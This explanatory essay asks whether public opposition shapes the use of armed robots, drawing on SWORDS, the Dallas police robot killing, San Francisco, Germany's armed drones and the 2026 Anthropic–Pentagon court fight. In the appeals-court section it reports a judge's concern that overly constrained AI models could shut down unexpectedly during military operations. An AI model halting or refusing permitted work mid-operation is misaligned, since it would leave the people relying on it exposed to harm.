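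Commanders kept the robots in fixed positions, where a gun on a tripod could have done much the same job, and the army never bought the larger fleet it had considered. Fahey warned that after one really bad accident, it could take 10 or 20 years before anyone tried again. He was worried about both safety and how people would react to a failure. Commanders also hesitated because the robot was slow and the army already had guns that soldiers could fire remotely from inside an armoured vehicle. Soldiers used those guns widely, so they seem to have doubted this particular robot rather than objected to remote firing in general.

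Just Security describes a later case of people using less autonomy than a weapon offers. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to approve each attack. Just Security attributes such restraint partly to how comfortable people are with the weapon and partly to technical limits. As with SWORDS, an outsider can't easily tell how much each contributed.

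### Dallas: a decision made in one night

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas at the end of a protest march. The police cornered him in a college building and spent hours negotiating and exchanging fire with him. David Brown, the police chief, then approved a plan to attach about a pound of explosive to a bomb disposal robot, drive the robot close to Johnson and detonate the explosive. The blast killed him. It was probably the first time American police had used a robot to kill someone.

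The officers knew who their target was, steered the robot to him and chose when to detonate the charge. Until then, they could have called off the attack. The attack met both conditions of ultimate human control more clearly than almost any battlefield attack does.

Nobody outside the police could object beforehand, because the police improvised the plan that night. Afterwards, civil liberties advocates and legal scholars worried that robots would make deadly force too easy to use. Brown replied that any other plan would have put more officers in danger and that he would do the same again. In 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers involved.

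That outcome is weak evidence that the public accepts lethal police robots. Police may lawfully shoot a man who still poses a deadly threat, so the grand jury could have reached its decision without any particular view of robots. Many people who tolerated the killing of someone who had just shot five officers might reject a standing policy that let police use robots this way.

### San Francisco: a decision that opinion changed

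A 2021 California law requires police departments to get local elected officials' approval for their rules on military-style equipment, so San Francisco had to consider its policy on police robots in public. One member of the city's Board of Supervisors proposed banning the use of robots as force against any person. The police replaced that with a rule that allowed officers to use robots for deadly force when lives were in imminent danger and no other option was better. They said they had no plans to put guns on robots but might send one in with an explosive charge, as police in Dallas had done.

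On 29 November 2022 the board approved the policy by eight votes to three, after adding safeguards during the debate. Officers would first have to try other tactics or conclude that those would fail, and only a few of the most senior officers could authorise a robot to kill.

Civil liberties groups, community organisations and the three supervisors who had voted no continued to object, and protesters gathered outside City Hall. One supervisor who had voted yes said publicly that he regretted his vote. City ordinances need a second vote, which is usually a formality. On 6 December the board used that vote to ban deadly force by robot temporarily, and sent the question back to a committee.

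This is the clearest case of public opposition changing a decision. The same board considered the same proposal twice in seven days, and the main change in between was the public reaction. But protesters are not a random sample of the city, so the reversal shows the effect of loud opposition, whether or not most residents shared it. News coverage around the world probably embarrassed some supervisors. They also gave up little by reversing the vote, since the police had no robot ready to use this way and no emergency under way. A board voting the week after a shooting like the one in Dallas might have decided differently.

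### Germany: a decision that opinion delayed

Germany debated for about nine years whether its armed forces should have armed drones. They had flown unarmed ones over Afghanistan, and in 2013 the defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, argued for arming them to protect soldiers on the ground. A crew would fly the drone remotely and decide whether to fire each missile.

Opponents of armed drones included the Left party, peace groups and many Greens and Social Democrats. They feared that governments would find it easier to use force when their own pilots were safe, and they associated the drones with American targeted killings. Some also saw armed drones as a step towards weapons that choose their own targets.

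In 2018 Germany's parliament approved leasing Heron TP drones from Israel. The drones could carry weapons but were to be leased without them. Two years later the defence ministry organised a public debate about arming them, and a decision seemed close. In December 2020 the leaders of the Social Democrats, who were part of the governing coalition, refused to go ahead, saying the country had not debated the question enough. The party's defence spokesman, who had supported arming the drones, resigned from that post.

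A year later, the Social Democrats formed a new government with the Greens and the liberal Free Democrats. Their coalition agreement of November 2021 allowed armed drones, subject to binding and transparent conditions. It rejected both extrajudicial killings by drone and lethal autonomous weapons entirely beyond human control. In April 2022, parliamentary committees approved the money for the missiles.

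That vote came six weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the invasion probably made it easier, but the parties had made the main concession three months before the invasion. Coalition bargaining may explain much of that concession, since the Free Democrats had favoured the drones. So may the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, in which drones destroyed many tanks. Opponents kept the drones unarmed for years and obtained written limits on their use, but they did not prevent the decision to arm them.

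### Objections that human control does not answer

People in San Francisco and Germany objected to weapons even though a person would have controlled every shot. San Francisco's supervisors tightened that control by reserving the decision to kill for senior officers, but the protests continued.

Many opponents in San Francisco did not trust the police with another way to kill, so a rule about which officer presses the button would not have reassured them. In Germany, opponents worried that remote killing would become too easy and that a government might use it far from any battlefield. Replacing the road robot's approval setting with the choice setting would not have satisfied either group, because they wanted limits on when anyone could use the weapon, or no weapon at all.

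Human control still mattered to some opponents, who expected remotely piloted drones to lead to autonomous ones. A firm rule against autonomy might have reassured them, and the German coalition offered something like one. But manufacturers can't assume that the public will accept an armed robot because a person controls it. The survey experiments made people choose between a human pilot and a computer program, while people in San Francisco and Germany could also choose to have no armed robot.

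### Anthropic's two red lines

In 2026 the most prominent objector was a supplier, Anthropic, which makes Claude. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail how the company fell out with the Pentagon.

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let military users do some things that ordinary customers could not, including offensive cyber operations, but had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare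 and mass surveillance.

Anthropic's case against autonomous warfare was mainly that Claude could not yet do it reliably. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that the limits came from knowing how the models fail. The company also said that giving up the limits would contradict its deeply held values. In Horowitz and Maxey's terms, this was a moral conviction that rested largely on outcomes, so a reliable enough model could weaken it.

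Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing over who would set the limit on such weapons. The Pentagon relied on the law and its own policy, which allows autonomous weapons after a senior review. Anthropic wanted the limit in the contract, where a new defense secretary could not remove it alone.

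The Pentagon had a reasonable objection to that. Elected governments normally decide how an army fights, and few people would want a weapon's maker to choose its targets. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. A commander facing incoming missiles could not stop to do that. The judge, Rita Lin, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

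Neither side's terms would have guaranteed ultimate human control. Anthropic's red line still let Claude propose targets to an operator who might approve them without reviewing them. The company also had no technical way to enforce the limit and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide the software. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the company was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using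 Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with the company. In March the Pentagon formally designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had misused a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Nobody disputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model after the Pentagon had installed it. On 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

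The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind this designation is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system. The majority held that the person need not intend harm, and that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company later had no access to the model. It also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

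Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority, was worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Such a shutdown could lead to deaths, for example if the software were helping to defend a ship. But protecting against shutdowns can increase the risk that a machine kills without a human decision, and vice versa. Testing can reduce both risks, and according to Lin, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it for operations.

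Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her reading of the law matters to any supplier that wants to limit how an army uses its product. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the majority's reasoning would also apply to a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

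On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, Lin's injunction still blocks the wider bans, but the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own contracts.

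The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and set 30 September as the deadline for ending all work with the company. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC interview of 20 November in which Michael said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development. Lin's account of the talks mentions only the two red lines, so Michael was either describing other terms or overstating the disagreement.

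### What the refusal changed

The Pentagon lost a supplier because of Anthropic's refusal, but it did not change its policy on autonomous weapons. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor on a very difficult day. The two courts ruled on procurement, procedure and free speech, but not on whether a machine may kill without a human decision.

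The case is also weak evidence of what the wider public thinks, since the company's leaders made the choice. The appeals court's docket lists outside supporters of Anthropic, including Catholic theologians and ethicists, former heads of the armed services, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting for themselves. A fellow of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief for the government. The briefs for Anthropic suggest that the refusal had support within several professions. They do not show how many people oppose autonomous weapons, because many of the other briefs came from free speech groups and business associations, which had their own reasons for filing.

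Other companies may draw different lessons from what followed. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, yet it sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A rich company can evidently survive such a refusal, but a small manufacturer of gun turrets with one military customer probably could not.

### Public conscience as a legal argument

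Public opinion can influence decisions to deploy armed robots through votes, protests and refusals to sell. Campaigners argue that it can also matter legally under the Martens clause, which refers to "the dictates of public conscience". Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer, proposed the clause at the Hague peace conference of 1899, and states repeated it in the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions in 1977.

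Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of the words "public conscience". On the narrowest reading, the clause only confirms that older customary law still applies when a treaty does not cover an issue. On a middle reading, judges should use humanity and conscience to interpret unclear rules, such as how much care an attacker must take before an autonomous weapon fires. On the broadest reading, a weapon that offends the public conscience is unlawful even if no other rule forbids it. Public opposition alone could make the road robot's overnight setting unlawful only on this last reading.

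In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the Martens Clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology. Yet the judges could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. Since the clause did not settle the matter for nuclear weapons, it is unlikely to settle it for armed robots. No international court appears to have outlawed a weapon based on the clause alone.

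The best argument for using polls is that the clause refers to the *public* conscience. If only governments' statements counted, it would add little to customary law, which already depends on what states do and believe they must do. Polls can reach people whose governments don't ask for their views. Most opponents in the Ipsos poll also gave moral reasons, which sound like expressions of conscience.

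Using polls to judge whether a weapon is lawful has serious difficulties, though. Answers change with the wording, as the 2026 survey showed, and there is no agreement on how large a majority must be, in how many countries or for how long. A majority can also approve of something terrible. In August 1945, Gallup found that 85 percent of Americans approved of dropping atomic bombs on Japanese cities. If a poll can make a weapon unlawful, it is hard to explain why this poll should not have counted in favour of the atomic bomb.

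Many Germans sincerely objected to armed drones with human pilots, but hardly any lawyer would say that their objection made those drones illegal. Anyone who uses polls as a legal argument against autonomous weapons has to explain why public conscience should count for those weapons but not for piloted drones. They could answer that the objection to autonomous weapons is more widespread and more clearly moral, but they would need evidence of how the same people view both weapons.

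Polls seem most useful as evidence alongside religious teaching, the positions of professional bodies and votes at the United Nations. They can help show that moral unease is common, but they cannot show by themselves that a weapon is unlawful. The clause would not have applied in San Francisco or Dallas anyway, because it belongs to the law of war and the police work under other rules.

### Whether war overrides reluctance

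Public acceptance might matter only in peacetime. Ukraine, fighting for its survival, has deployed armed ground robots in large numbers. German parties that had hesitated for years funded the missiles within weeks of Russia's invasion. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, support for military AI rose with willingness to use force and, in Britain and the United States, with trust in the United States.

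War also affected the rulings in the Anthropic case. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. It weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against judges managing military technology "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the September ruling excused the lack of a hearing before the designation partly because the war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute.

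Threat clearly affects these decisions, but the evidence doesn't show that it always determines them. SWORDS went to Iraq during the war, and commanders still held it back. The German parties had made their concession before the invasion. Even in Ukraine, the makers and users of ground robots have kept a person in the decision to fire, largely for their own safety. War seems to make people more willing to have armed robots, but it has less consistently made them willing to give up control.

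The way each decision was made may explain the results at least as well as the level of threat.

| Decision | Who had to approve it | What objections did |
|---|---|---|
| SWORDS, 2007 | Army officials and commanders | Doubts inside the army limited its use; public opinion had no visible effect |
| Dallas, 2016 | The police chief, within hours | Came too late to affect it |
| San Francisco, 2022 | Elected supervisors, in two public votes | Reversed it |
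| Germany, 2013–2022 | Governing parties and parliament | Delayed it and added conditions |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The Pentagon and its supplier, by contract | Cost the Pentagon a supplier; left its weapons policy unchanged |

Public opposition had its largest effects where elected representatives had to vote publicly before anyone could use the weapon. Five cases are too few to prove that this was the cause, and they were not chosen at random, but the explanation fits the details. Opponents in San Francisco had a second vote to influence, and those in Germany had a budget they could try to block. The American directive on autonomous weapons gives the public no comparable opportunity, because officials carry out its reviews in private. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would buy far more weapons under those rules, and Congress could insist on a public vote only by using its control of funding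 or changing the law.
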